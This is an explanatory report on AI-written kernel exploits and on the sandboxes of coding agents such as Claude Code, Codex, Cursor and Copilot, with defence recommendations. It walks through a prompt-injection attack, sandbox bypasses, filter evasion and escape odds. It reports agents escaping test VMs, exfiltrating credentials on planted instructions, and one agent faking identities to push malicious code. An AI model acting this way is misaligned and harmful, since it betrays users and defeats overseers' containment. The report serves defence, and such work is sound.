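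An honest researcher might send almost the same request about a router, and an honest programmer might send the one about buttons, so a filter strict enough to stop the attacker would also stop them. Vetting helps because the company can consider who is asking as well as what they ask for, but it can't help once someone has fooled the vetting and has the model.

Attackers also try to make ordinary models better at this work. Google saw some attackers experimenting with an add-on for Claude that contains lessons from more than 85,000 vulnerabilities reported to a Chinese platform between 2010 and 2016. The add-on is meant to help the model find logic errors it would otherwise miss.

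A company that detects misuse can close the account, so attackers treat accounts as disposable. One group linked to China tried to use a script that registers premium accounts, bypasses checks for automated sign-ups and immediately cancels the subscription. Another used a relay that pools accounts from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI. Such a relay can divide an attacker's requests among many accounts, making it harder for any one company to recognize their combined purpose.

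Attackers also steal access to paid AI services and cloud computers, according to *Google warns of AI-powered cyberattacks in live ops* (Mitchell, 2026). In March, the criminal group TeamPCP claimed responsibility for compromising LiteLLM, a widely used program that connects other software to AI models. Google warned that this could expose many of the keys companies use to access those models.

An attacker who steals a key can make its owner pay for the search, so the cost would not be a deterrent, although a large bill might alert the owner to the theft. A key to an ordinary account still gives the attacker only a filtered model. A vetted partner's key would be much more valuable, so access controls on the strongest models work only if the partners keep their keys secure.

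### Open-weight models

An attacker who downloads an open-weight model needs no account, and the model's developer can't see or block the attacker's requests. The model may still refuse some requests, but the attacker can train it not to.

Open-weight models have so far shown little skill at writing exploits and escaping sandboxes. In ExploitGym in May, GLM-5.1 exploited only 4 flaws, while Mythos Preview exploited 157. The open-weight models in SandboxEscapeBench escaped only from badly configured containers.

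These results are old for such a fast-moving field. Cheng and colleagues noted in May that the strongest models of February could "only barely" develop exploits, even with most defences off. Mythos Preview was writing complete exploits by April, and an open-weight developer could have made a similar jump since the spring. Z.ai's newer GLM-5.3 has helped find more than 1,000 critical vulnerabilities in open-source software, which suggests real progress but doesn't show that the model can exploit them.

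A good harness can also help models find vulnerabilities. A post from May, *Getting LLMs Drunk to Find Remote Linux Kernel OOB Writes (and More)*, describes a self-organizing team of agents that found more than 20 catalogued vulnerabilities in a few months. Two of them, CVE-2026-31432 and CVE-2026-31433, are in ksmbd, the Linux kernel's file-sharing server, where Heelan had found a flaw with o3 a year earlier. Both let an attacker on another machine write outside the permitted memory without logging in.

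Such flaws are potentially more dangerous than the 948 that OpenAI exploited, because those all require the attacker to already be running a program on the machine. But the file-server flaws affect only machines that use this file-sharing server, and an attacker would still have to turn a stray write into control of the kernel. Still, the post is evidence that people outside the big AI companies can build a system that finds serious kernel flaws. An attacker could build a similar system around an open-weight model, and the model might then do better than its ExploitGym score suggests.

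### Anthropic's forecast

On 22 May 2026, Cheng and colleagues predicted that models at the level of Mythos Preview would be widely available in 6 to 12 months, or between 22 November 2026 and 22 May 2027. They expected writing exploits to require much less expertise as a result. Early December is two weeks into that period, and whether the forecast has already come true depends on what "widely available" means.

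The forecast probably came true early if it means that anyone can pay to use a model with similar skill. GPT-5.6 Sol was available to OpenAI's customers in July. It scored higher on ExploitGym than Mythos Preview had, though it had no time limit. It also found roughly 190 root flaws in Linux that month, which suggests a high level of skill.

Whether attackers can use this skill freely depends on how well the filters work against people who disguise their requests, and there is little public evidence about that. Pwn.ai's work on PwnEscape shows that at least one outside company could do serious kernel research with Sol, but OpenAI may have approved that work.

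In the strictest sense, the forecast comes true only if anyone can download such a model and run it without filters. GLM-5.1 was far from that level in May, and GLM-5.3's success at finding flaws doesn't show that it has got there. A good test would be whether an open-weight model can exploit about 150 of ExploitGym's flaws within two hours, including a dozen in the kernel. If one does so by 22 May 2027, the forecast will have come true even in this sense, and nobody will be able to recall the copies already downloaded.

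## What the sandbox around a coding agent stops, and what it does not

An attacker with a kernel exploit still needs a way to run it on the victim's computer. One way is to take over a coding agent, since coding agents routinely run code. The sandbox limits what the attacker can do next, but the attacker can cause many kinds of harm without breaking out of it.

### Four sandboxes and their default settings

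Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex, the code editor Cursor and GitHub's Copilot all include a sandbox that runs on the programmer's own computer. All four sandboxes restrict processes, so the commands inside share a kernel with the system the agent runs on. On macOS they use Seatbelt, the part of the operating system that checks a program's actions against a list of rules. On Linux, Claude Code, Codex and Copilot use bubblewrap, a tool that starts a program with a limited view of the computer's files and network. Codex also filters system calls. Cursor relies mainly on Landlock, a Linux kernel feature that restricts access to files.

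The sandboxes differ more in their default settings than in their mechanisms. The first row below shows whether each sandbox is on by default, and the other rows describe it once it is on.

| | Claude Code | Codex | Cursor | Copilot (command-line version) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At first use | Off | On | On | Off |
| On Windows | Only inside WSL2 | OpenAI's own sandbox | Only inside WSL2 | Microsoft's process containers |
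| Files that commands can read | Nearly all the user's files | Nearly all the user's files | Nearly all the user's files | The project, plus some system and tool folders |
| Files that commands can change | Project and temporary folders | Project and temporary folders | Project and temporary folders | Project and temporary folders, plus some caches |
| Internet access | Each new site needs approval | Off | A built-in list of developer sites | On |

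WSL2 is Microsoft's way of running Linux on Windows, in a virtual machine with its own kernel. Cursor's *Terminal* describes the network as blocked by default, but the default setting it lists allows sites that Cursor has selected. Both can be true if Cursor blocks everything else.

Claude Code's sandbox is off by default, so new users rely on the questions Claude Code asks before it runs commands. Even when the sandbox is on, Claude Code by default runs commands without it if the sandbox can't start, for example because a program it needs is missing. The other agents are stricter. Cursor asks before running commands if the Linux kernel is too old for its sandbox. Codex on macOS refuses to run a command if it can't enforce the chosen limits, and GitHub's *Configuring local sandbox settings* describes similar behaviour in the Copilot app.

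Codex works inside the project without asking, but according to OpenAI it needs approval to change files elsewhere or use the network. Claude Code asks for approval the first time a command tries to reach a new site. When the sandbox blocks a command, all four agents can request permission to run it with fewer restrictions.

Windows was harder to support. Wiesen explains in *Building a safe, effective sandbox to enable Codex on Windows* why OpenAI wrote its own sandbox. Windows includes a disposable virtual machine that would have isolated the agent better, but Codex has to work with the programmer's actual files and tools, and the Home edition of Windows lacks this feature. OpenAI's first version limited network access by changing settings that most programs obey but a hostile program could ignore. The current version runs commands under a separate Windows account and blocks that account's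 traffic with a firewall rule.

Setting this up requires an administrator's permission. If an employer doesn't allow it, Codex can fall back on the older design, which OpenAI's *Windows* describes as weaker. Copilot has a similar problem on Windows, where a program that ignores the proxy settings can get around the user's rules about which sites to contact.

GitHub (2026) released Copilot's local sandbox as a preview in June, built on Microsoft's MXC technology. InfoQ (2026) reported that month that Microsoft warned in its documentation that MXC's profiles should not yet be treated as security boundaries. GitHub has since limited the sandbox to recent versions of Windows 11, but that alone doesn't show that the warning is out of date.

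### One attack, step by step

Suppose the programmer who opened the booby-trapped payment guide is using Claude Code on a Linux laptop, with the sandbox on and at its default settings.

The hidden paragraph first has to take over the agent, and a kernel exploit doesn't help with that. The sandbox doesn't prevent the takeover, because it restricts commands, and the model has only read text. Codex reduces this risk a little by taking search results from OpenAI's stored copies of web pages by default, instead of fetching the live pages. OpenAI still tells users not to trust the results, and an attacker can also plant text in a project's own files.

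The agent then runs the attacker's code. The sandbox permits this because the agent also has to run the programmer's own tests and build tools. If the programmer has chosen the mode that approves sandboxed commands automatically, Claude Code runs the code without prompting for approval. The code can change the project, but it can't change the programmer's startup files or Claude Code's own settings.

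The attacker could now use a kernel exploit, which is just another program that makes system calls. The exploit fails if the kernel has the relevant patch or the sandbox blocks something it needs. Claude Code stops sandboxed commands from creating user namespaces, which should defeat exploits like the one from STAR Labs. On Linux, Cursor's sandbox instead creates a user namespace and runs commands as root inside it. How much kernel code this exposes depends on which root privileges Cursor removes.

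Bubblewrap needs user namespaces, which recent versions of Ubuntu restrict. Anthropic gives two workarounds. One exempts only bubblewrap, while the other lifts the restriction for every program until the next restart. The first is better, because the second removes a useful defence from the whole computer in order to start the sandbox.

Next, the attacker's code looks for something to steal. Without a kernel exploit, it can read nearly all the programmer's files, including SSH keys, except any the programmer has told Claude Code to block. A kernel exploit would let it read the blocked files too, as well as those belonging to other accounts. The exploit could also defeat masking, an optional feature that gives commands a placeholder instead of a password or key. A proxy outside the sandbox replaces the placeholder with the real secret when a command contacts an approved site. An attacker with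 root on the laptop could take the secret from the proxy.

Finally, the code has to send the data out, and the sandbox helps most at this step. On Linux, a sandboxed command has no network connection of its own and can reach the internet only through the proxy, which checks the name of each site. If the attacker's site is new, Claude Code asks the programmer, who can refuse.

It's also where a kernel exploit would help the attacker most. The kernel enforces the network restrictions, so code that controls the kernel can remove them and connect to any site. Only a barrier outside the laptop, such as a company firewall, could then stop the data from leaving. OpenAI's network controls did this in July, when they blocked an agent that had gained root.

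With default settings, Copilot's sandbox lets commands reach the internet but keeps them out of most of the user's home folder. An attacker's code inside it could send out the whole project without an exploit, so a kernel exploit would mainly give it access to the rest of the computer.

### Losses that need no kernel exploit

**Approved websites.** Anthropic warns that allowing a broad site such as github.com can let data leave the sandbox. The proxy checks which site a command contacts, but by default it doesn't examine what the command sends. Anyone can open a GitHub account, so the agent could upload stolen files to an attacker's account. Cursor's built-in list of approved sites includes GitHub, GitLab and dozens of others. Code may also be able to reach an unapproved site by giving the proxy the name of an approved one.

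OpenAI's *Permissions* notes that allowing a site doesn't make it trustworthy. OpenAI gives its own staff a narrower policy, which permits the sites Codex is expected to use and requires approval for unfamiliar ones. That leaves an attacker fewer places to send data, but some of the expected sites may still accept uploads.

**Exposed credentials.** An attacker can keep using a stolen key or password long after the agent has stopped. Copilot's sandbox lets commands read the settings of package managers (the tools that install other people's code), including any login tokens stored there, because installations may need them. Internet access is also on by default, so hostile code can read a token and send it to the attacker. If the token allows publishing packages, the attacker could put malicious code into software that other people install.

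Copilot masks Git and GitHub credentials by default, but GitHub's *Using local sandboxing* notes that masking doesn't hide secrets stored in files. If the user approves running a command outside the sandbox, that command may receive the real secrets. Claude Code has no built-in list of credentials to protect, so users have to name the files and variables themselves.

The agent has to be able to change the project, and the programmer will probably run that project outside the sandbox. If hostile code alters a test script and the programmer later runs it in an ordinary terminal, the attacker gets all the programmer's rights without breaking out of the sandbox.

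The companies protect the most obvious targets. Codex, for instance, makes Git's data folder read-only. They can't make all the project's scripts read-only, because programmers often want the agent to edit them. Programmers can protect themselves by checking the agent's changes before running them, though a small malicious change can be easy to miss in a large batch.

**Tools outside the sandbox.** Claude Code's sandbox covers shell commands, but not its built-in file tools or MCP servers, which are programs that connect an agent to other services. If the user blocks sandboxed commands from reading a file, the built-in file reader may still open it because the reader follows separate rules. The Antigravity demonstration involved the reverse mistake, with Google's setting covering the file reader but not the terminal. Copilot's command-line version puts local MCP servers inside its sandbox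 by default. Anthropic explains that Claude Code users can get a similar result by running the whole program inside a sandbox.

Windows computers that run Claude Code inside WSL2 have another gap. Unless the user has installed an optional filter, a sandboxed Linux command may be able to start Windows programs, which the Linux sandbox doesn't confine.

Cursor notes that even basic test and build steps can need unexpected permissions, so harmless commands often fail in a strict sandbox. The programmer then sees a request for more access. After enough of these requests, people pay less attention to what they are approving, which Anthropic calls "approval fatigue".

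A single approval can let a command run outside the sandbox from then on. Cursor offers to add a blocked command to a list of commands that always run without the sandbox. In Claude Code, a rule that approves a command in advance also approves rerunning it outside the sandbox if it fails inside. A programmer who writes such a rule for a common download tool to avoid repeated approval prompts may therefore have removed that tool's network limits.

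OpenAI's alternative is to have a second Codex agent judge these requests. OpenAI argues that a team of agents can't stop every few minutes to wait for a person. The reviewing agent considers what the user wanted and what harm the action could do. It won't get tired of reading requests, but it is a language model too, so it can misjudge them. It doesn't review actions that stay inside the sandbox, so it wouldn't catch the altered test script.

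Lists of forbidden commands are a poor substitute for a sandbox, because there are many ways to write a command that has the same effect. Rashidi describes a study called ShellSieve, which tested 1,709 such lists from GitHub and found that between 69% and 98.6% were vulnerable, depending on the kind of bypass. An operating-system sandbox doesn't have this weakness, because it restricts what the program does, however the command is written.

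### Flaws that the companies have patched

These losses can all occur when the software works as designed. The agents have also had flaws of their own. Rashidi checked three of them against the US government's vulnerability database:

- Claude Code could run code from an untrusted project before the user had agreed to trust the folder. Anthropic fixed this flaw, CVE-2025-59536, in version 1.0.111.
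- A malicious project could make Claude Code leak data, including the keys to the user's Anthropic account, again before the user had agreed to trust it. Anthropic fixed this flaw, CVE-2026-21852, in version 2.0.65.
- GitHub Copilot and Microsoft's Visual Studio had a command injection flaw, CVE-2025-53773, which means that text the software should have treated as data could run as a command. Microsoft fixed it in Visual Studio version 17.14.12.

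None of these was a kernel flaw. In the two Claude Code cases, the user could have made the right decision and still lost data, because the damage happened before that decision took effect.

Users can forbid Claude Code from retrying blocked commands outside the sandbox. Before version 2.1.285, a settings file in the project could override that choice, so a project downloaded from an attacker could have weakened the sandbox meant to contain it. In the ordinary mode, the user would still have had to approve the retry.

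The Pwn2Own contest in Berlin confirmed that more than one company's products had such flaws. Its rules excluded attacks that worked only when the user had turned off the permission system. One contestant won $40,000 for breaking Codex by exploiting a single flaw in how it handled input, and two separate entries broke Cursor. Several entries against Claude Code and Codex used flaws that the companies already knew about.

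### Ready-made and improvised exploits

If the attacker does need a kernel exploit, they can write it beforehand and get the agent to run it on the laptop, or they can have the captured agent write one during the attack. Most of the laboratory results concern agents that write exploits, but attackers have good reasons to prefer writing the exploit beforehand.

An attacker can develop an exploit elsewhere and have the victim's agent run it. They can use the strongest model they can get, try to get around its filters, work on the exploit for days and crash as many test machines as they like. The victim's agent only has to start a program, which even a weak model can do. It may do this unknowingly if the exploit is hidden in one of the project's packages or tests. Filters that look for requests to write exploits may miss the attack, because the agent receives no such request.

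The cost per victim can also be low. At OpenAI's average of $1,280 per exploited flaw, an exploit that works on a thousand computers costs about $1.28 per computer. The attacker may pay nothing if a suitable exploit is already public, as the Copy Fail script is.

The attacker's main difficulty is matching the exploit to the victim's kernel version, and an exploit written for Linux won't work on a Mac. The exploit also has to reach the victim's machine. Turning off the agent's network access stops it from downloading the exploit, but doesn't help if the exploit is already in the project folder. If the kernel has the patch for a flaw, a ready-made exploit for that flaw fails, however good the attacker's model was.

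An agent that has to write its own exploit can check the kernel version, look for an insecure setting and try something else when its first idea fails, but this requires far more from the model than running a ready-made exploit. Marchand and colleagues found that smaller models often managed simple escapes but did much worse when they had to adapt an exploit or compile code. Claude Haiku escaped in only 18% of attempts, far less often than the larger Opus 4.5. Using a small model in a coding agent therefore reduces the risk of improvised exploits but hardly affects the risk from ready-made ones.

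The planted text also has to keep the agent working through a long series of suspicious steps despite the model's usual filters. OpenAI's filters stopped GPT-5.5 in ExploitGym, but an attacker could test different wordings on the same model from their own account until one worked.

Time is another obstacle. In ExploitGym, the two leading models took more than an hour per task on average, even though they were given the flaw. A programmer waiting for a payment feature would probably notice an agent that spent an hour studying the kernel. If the agent was running overnight, the programmer might not notice until morning. The victim would pay for the model's work, so the cost would matter little to the attacker unless a spending limit stopped the agent.

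The sandbox also makes it harder for the agent to improvise an exploit. Without internet access, the agent can't download the kernel's source code or look up published exploits, so it has to rely on what the model learned in training and what is already on the laptop. Running a ready-made exploit doesn't require any of this research.

Attackers can also combine the two methods by supplying an exploit that nearly works and having the agent adjust it, much as OpenAI's test agents adapted a public exploit in July. This takes less skill than starting from scratch, and the attacker doesn't have to match the exploit to the victim's kernel. It still requires a fairly capable model that doesn't refuse tasks that look like an attack.

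Ready-made exploits are the more pressing danger for someone running a coding agent on a laptop. Better filters on the agent's model would do little to stop them, but updating the kernel promptly stops any that rely on the flaw being fixed.

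## How cheap kernel exploits change the choice of sandbox

Most of today's sandboxes date from when working kernel exploits were scarce. Only specialists could write them, and each use risked exposing the flaw and getting it fixed. People who had exploits therefore saved them for valuable targets, and ordinary programmers could reasonably rely on a sandbox that shared their laptop's kernel. According to Bugcrowd, companies also set patching schedules and security budgets on the assumption that the number of people looking for kernel flaws limits how many new ones are found.

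### What is left of the old assumption

Linux kernel exploits are no longer expensive to produce. OpenAI's average of about $1,280 per exploited flaw is far below the $20,000 to $70,000 that hacking contests have paid, though a prize also includes the winner's profit. Bugcrowd's writer guessed in April that the cost of finding deep logic flaws had fallen about tenfold.

Cheaper exploits make less valuable targets worth attacking. Suppose an attacker expects to make $50 from each laptop. An exploit that costs $50,000 pays for itself only after 1,000 laptops, but one that costs $1,280 does so after 26. An attack on 26 laptops is also less likely to attract notice, and if somebody fixes the flaw, the attacker loses much less.

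Other parts of the assumption have held up better. The attacker still has to get a program running on a machine whose kernel has the flaw. Exploits that break out of a virtual machine are much rarer than exploits that give an ordinary user root, and PwnEscape took a team of specialists weeks. In April, the exploit broker Crowdfense was still offering up to $7 million, with the highest prices for universal, reliable exploits. There is still no public case of a criminal using a kernel exploit written by AI, but it would be unwise to wait for one. In December, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) wrote in *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* that AI's progress "changes the risk calculus for all organisations".

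### Six places to run an agent

| Where the agent runs | What an attacker must break | Cost to the user | Record so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Process restrictions | The rules or the laptop's kernel | Almost no delay, but harmless commands sometimes fail | Shares a kernel in which OpenAI exploited 948 flaws, though the rules may block some of those exploits |
| Container | A careless setting, the container software or the laptop's kernel | Quick start, but the user has to install tools inside | Dirty Cow, Dirty Pipe, Copy Fail and Leaky Vessels |
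| User-space kernel | gVisor, then the laptop's kernel | Some programs run slowly or not at all | Copy Fail did not affect it, and no agent escaped in one small test |
| MicroVM | The hypervisor or the host kernel code behind it | Quick start, but more work to set up, and Firecracker runs only on Linux | PwnEscape gave root on a test host |
| Full virtual machine | The hypervisor, a simulated device or the host kernel code behind them | Slower start, and more memory and disk space | Two escapes in the Trail of Bits test |
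| Separate or remote computer | Another system that it can reach over the network | Money, and the trouble of moving work back and forth | A kernel exploit stays on that computer, but OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face over the network |

The order of the rows follows from how much each option shares with the laptop, and isn't a measured ranking.

A container can fail without a kernel flaw. Rashidi describes one such case, Leaky Vessels, a 2024 flaw in runc, the program that starts most containers. Runc accidentally left open a reference to a folder on the host, and a specially made container could use it to reach the host's files. Sophos reports that the developers of OpenClaw, an open-source agent that can run its tools in Docker containers, call this arrangement "not a perfect security boundary". On a Mac or Windows computer, Docker Desktop runs Linux containers inside a virtual machine,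 so a Linux kernel exploit would first give the attacker control of the virtual machine's kernel, not the computer's own.

Where the software that enforces the rules runs also matters. Red Hat (2026) points out that OpenShell, a sandbox for agents, runs its proxy and supervisor on the same kernel as the agent's programs. An attack on the kernel could therefore corrupt both and stop them from enforcing the rules. Red Hat's own product uses Kata Containers, which put each workload in a lightweight virtual machine with its own kernel.

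A virtual machine doesn't remove this problem entirely, because a kernel exploit can be useful to an attacker who never leaves the virtual machine. Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work, runs code in a virtual machine with six main isolation mechanisms. Two of them are outside the guest's kernel and should still work if the agent becomes root in the guest, but the other four depend on that kernel. Anthropic also added a proxy to stop attackers from uploading files to their own Anthropic accounts. The proxy runs inside the virtual machine, so an attacker with root there could presumably get around it.

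Anthropic's experience also shows the practical drawbacks of a virtual machine. At first the whole agent ran inside it, so Cowork was unusable whenever the machine failed to start. Anthropic moved the agent outside and kept only code execution inside. Companies then complained that their security software, which runs on the host, couldn't monitor activity inside the virtual machine. Anthropic lets administrators retrieve event logs afterwards, but admits this is no substitute for live monitoring.

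Owners can make a virtual machine harder to escape by turning off features they don't need and limiting the programs on the host. During the Trail of Bits test, the agent found a flaw in the code that draws the virtual machine's screen, but couldn't use it because the engineer had turned the display off. The agent also found a flaw in the host's printing service, but AppArmor, a Linux feature that restricts what individual programs can do, stopped the agent from using that flaw to read the secret file.

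### What official bodies advise

The NCSC published interim advice on agents on 20 August 2026, after several incidents in which agents did things nobody had asked for (Mascellino, 2026, *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems*). Turner, in *NCSC Publishes Interim Guidance on Agentic AI Security*, reports that the NCSC wants agents to always run in a sandbox. The agency describes options for isolating the computer that range from running the agent alongside other work with no isolation to giving it dedicated hardware.

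For the network, it sets out four levels, which Heaton (2026), in *NCSC has written the rules for AI that acts on its own*, lists:

1. The agent can reach the whole internet.
2. It can reach only an approved list of sites.
3. It can reach only the service that runs its AI model.
4. It has no outside connection, and the model runs inside the sandbox.

Level 2 narrows the route by which data leaks, but approved sites such as GitHub still accept uploads. Heaton, a consultant, therefore overstates the protection in arguing that level 2 closes the route. Even level 3 would have allowed a user's files to be uploaded to an attacker's Anthropic account.

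For especially risky work, the NCSC recommends a disconnected environment, with the tools and information downloaded beforehand. It warns that agents may find flaws in the sandbox itself, and recommends several layers of isolation and regular checks of the settings. It also wants organisations to be able to stop an agent immediately by cutting both its network access and its connection to the model. Without the model, the agent can't plan its next step, but an exploit that is already running doesn't need the model, so the network has to be cut too.

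Other agencies give compatible advice. In May, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) and five partner agencies from the US, the UK, Canada and New Zealand suggested that organisations first ask whether they need an agent for a repetitive task, since some could drop the task or do it in a less risky way. In November, the Directorate's *Securing AI testing environments* added advice for people who test agents' hacking skills, including credentials that expire quickly and rehearsals of an emergency shutdown. It doesn't cover agents in everyday use.

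### A model of repeated attempts

A simple model shows how the strength of a sandbox and the quality of monitoring together affect the chance of escape. Suppose each attempt to escape has a chance p of succeeding and a chance d of ending the attack, because somebody notices it or the machine crashes. Otherwise nothing happens and the attacker tries again.

The attacker can succeed on the first attempt, or on the second after one harmless failure, and so on. The chance of a harmless failure is 1 − p − d, so the total chance of success is

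p + (1 − p − d)p + (1 − p − d)²p + … = p/(p + d).

If p is 0.05 and d is 0.01, the attacker eventually succeeds 83% of the time. Raising d to 0.20 reduces this to 20%.

| Chance that one attempt succeeds | Eventual success if d = 0.01 | Eventual success if d = 0.20 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 83% | 20% |
| 0.005 | 33% | 2% |

Only the ratio of p to d matters in this model, so halving the chance of an escape helps exactly as much as doubling the chance of catching a failed attempt. A virtual machine that makes escape ten times less likely brings no benefit in the model if it also makes failed attempts ten times less likely to be noticed. Companies' complaints about Cowork's virtual machine therefore deserve to be taken seriously.

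The price of an attempt hardly matters. With p at 0.05 and d at 0.01, the attack lasts about 17 attempts on average. Many attempts in the container tests by Marchand and colleagues cost about $1, and at that price the whole attack would cost about $17.

In this model, a second layer adds little against a patient attacker if nobody monitors it. If two independent layers each have p at 0.05 and d at 0.01, the attacker has a 69% chance of getting through both, compared with 83% for one layer. With d at 0.20, the chance drops from 20% for one layer to 4% for two.

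Trail of Bits recommends limiting how long an agent can run and starting each task in a fresh environment. If a time limit allows only five attempts, the chance of success falls from 83% to 22% when p is 0.05 and d is 0.01. Fresh environments are becoming more practical. Rashidi describes DeltaBox, a research system that restores a sandbox to an earlier state within milliseconds by saving only what has changed.

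Requiring a person to approve each command probably raises d less than one might hope. Anthropic found that users of Claude Code approved about 93% of its requests. Anthropic's automated reviewer stops about 83% of actions in which an agent oversteps its task, but an attacker can try to make a harmful action look routine.

The model leaves out several important things:

- Attempts on the same sandbox aren't independent, as the container tests showed. An agent can also learn from its failures, which raises p.
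- An attacker who has practised on a copy may need only one attempt. If p is 0.9, even a d of 0.05 leaves a 95% chance of success.
- Automatic restarts can turn a crash into another attempt.
- An attack can succeed and still be noticed. Quick detection then limits the damage, but the model counts the case as a plain success for the attacker.
- Many losses don't require an escape at all.

The values of d above are also only examples, since the container tests had no defender who might notice an attempt.

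### The race between patches and exploits

A patch protects the people who install it, but it also helps attackers exploit systems that haven't been updated. For the textbook mistake with the 64-byte space, the patch would add a line that rejects longer names, which reveals the faulty routine and the kind of input that triggers the flaw. An agent that starts from the patch can write the exploit without having to search for the flaw, and test it on an unpatched copy of the system.

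An agent can find and use a security fix even if the fix was published without being labelled as one. After the Trail of Bits engineer had installed all the updates for Debian 12, an older version of a popular Linux system, the agent examined libslirp, the library that gave the virtual machine its network connection. Debian had not yet patched a known vulnerability in its version of the library. In the library's newer code, the agent also found a fix for a second flaw, which nobody had catalogued as a vulnerability. It combined the two flaws to escape from the virtual machine.

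Linux developers often publish a fix well before anyone explains the flaw. For Copy Fail, the gap was four weeks, and an attacker whose agents read every kernel change could have used that time.

Attackers now need very little time to turn a fix into an exploit. City AM's *AI risks creating a cyber crunch for the UK’s national infrastructure* reports the NCSC's view that the time between the discovery of a flaw and an attack had already shrunk to days, and could shrink to hours. Some experiments have already taken only hours. Before the Debian updates, the Trail of Bits agent built an exploit for Januscape, a flaw disclosed a few weeks earlier that had no public exploit. The agent's exploit crashed the host about an hour after the agent started. Calif's staff had a working FreeBSD exploit eight hours after they first asked Claude for one.

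Installing a fix often takes much longer. Canonical's new cycle for Ubuntu updates is two weeks, and one of OpenAI's machines was still vulnerable to a published flaw after 18 days. Most attackers have also been slower than the laboratories. VulnCheck found a median of 80 days between a flaw's publication and the first sign of attacks.

Suppose an exploit is ready one day after a fix is released, and a laptop installs the fix after 14 days. The laptop is exposed for 13 days. If attackers took half as long, the exposure would grow by only half a day, whereas installing the fix in half the time would shorten it by seven days. Attackers are already so fast that the length of exposure depends almost entirely on how quickly the owner installs the fix.

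The NCSC therefore advises organisations to "update by default", except on systems where a faulty update could endanger people, according to Security Affairs' *AI speeds flaw discovery, forcing rapid updates, UK NCSC warns*. The Record reports that the agency expects a possibly unprecedented number of updates and thinks some old technology may not be worth keeping if nobody can secure it. Trail of Bits draws a similar conclusion about older Linux distributions that are slow to adopt fixes.

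Two mistakes can undo the benefit of quick updates. Operators may download a kernel update but postpone the restart it needs, or they may create a fresh virtual machine for each task from an outdated image, so that every new machine starts with flaws that later updates fixed.

Even perfect patching wouldn't have stopped the Trail of Bits agent. When the engineer rebuilt the virtual machine software from the latest source code, the agent still escaped after about 12 hours, using three previously unknown flaws and one that Debian had not yet patched in its kernel. But the updates made the escape much harder, which gives a defender more time to notice the attack and makes a time limit more likely to end it.

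### Virtual machines or better control of credentials

Security specialists disagree about what to fix first. Some want a virtual machine around every agent that runs code. Bugcrowd's writer argues that containers were never meant to be a security boundary, and that companies running different customers' code on one kernel need something stronger. In a discussion of Kata Containers reported by Superuser, Janet Kuo said that agents that run commands or use the network need strict sandboxing, while agents that only summarise text may be fine in an ordinary container. Coding agents clearly need the strict sandboxing. CrowdStrike's *Secure Agent Harness Execution* recommends a dedicated virtual machine with containers inside it and strict network limits imposed from outside. It says the virtual machine should never run on the operator's own workstation.

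Others would start with protecting credentials, limiting network access and monitoring, because most known losses involve no kernel exploit. NVIDIA's *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk* names planted instructions as the main threat to coding agents. In an exercise at Anthropic in February, a researcher emailed an employee a prompt to run in Claude Code. The prompt looked like a routine task but included an instruction to read the employee's cloud credentials and send them to an outside address. Claude did so in 24 of 25 trials. A virtual machine would have prevented the theft only if the credentials had been kept out of the machine.

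In a more alarming case, an agent in the AI Security Institute's own tests tried to insert malicious code into an open-source project and created false identities to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. The maintainer refused. The institute had deliberately given the agent internet access, so this wasn't an escape. The institute paused its riskiest cyber tests and resumed most of its work around the end of September, after tightening internet access and adding live monitoring, according to the institute's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026).

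A virtual machine is much harder to escape than a sandbox that shares the laptop's kernel, but it won't contain a strong model that has many hours and nobody watching. The Trail of Bits test gives some support to both points. Schneier (2026), in *Using a VM to Contain an AI Agent*, says of relying on a virtual machine, "It won't work", which is right about such a model. Trail of Bits recommends Firecracker, together with fewer privileges, better logging and active monitoring.

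On present evidence, limits on credentials and network access should come first, because they address the losses that people report and take little work to set up. Virtual machines also have an advantage besides protection against kernel exploits. A new virtual machine contains none of the user's files, so the user has to decide what to put in it. A process sandbox usually starts with nearly all the user's files readable, and the user has to remember what to block. For many people, starting without those files will matter more than having a separate kernel, but they lose this advantage if they share their whole home folder with the virtual machine.

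Network limits are also more reliable when enforced outside the machine that runs the agent, because an exploit for that machine's kernel can't remove them. If criminals were documented repeatedly using kernel exploits to escape from coding agents' sandboxes, virtual machines would become urgent even for low-risk work.

### Recommendations by level of risk

For a programmer who supervises an agent working on their own code, the sandbox built into the coding tool is probably enough. The programmer should check that it is on, block access to keys and passwords, and require approval for new websites. They should install kernel updates within a day or two and restart the computer.

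An agent that works overnight, reads the open web or handles unfamiliar code should run in a virtual machine or microVM. It needs a copy of the project, but not the programmer's home folder or main accounts. Any credentials should expire soon and work only for that project. A firewall or proxy outside the virtual machine should limit the agent's network access, and the programmer should review its changes before running them elsewhere. The virtual machine can then be deleted. If a virtual machine isn't practical, gVisor is better than an ordinary container.

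Companies that run strangers' code, or give agents access to customers' data, should use separate computers or microVMs on hosts that do nothing else. Each agent should have its own identity. A proxy can add credentials to approved requests so that the agent never sees them, as the NCSC suggests. Logs should go to a system that the agent can't change, and a person should investigate every unexplained crash before the agent restarts. Serious alerts need to reach someone at any hour.

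Anyone who asks an agent to find exploits, or runs one without its usual filters, should assume that it may attack the sandbox. The safest arrangement is dedicated hardware with all the tools already installed and no outside connection. If the model is too large to run there, the operator should allow a connection only to the model's service, and should restrict and record the requests. An internal service that can reach the internet counts as an outside connection, since OpenAI's agents got out through one in July. Before the first test, staff should rehearse shutting everything down.
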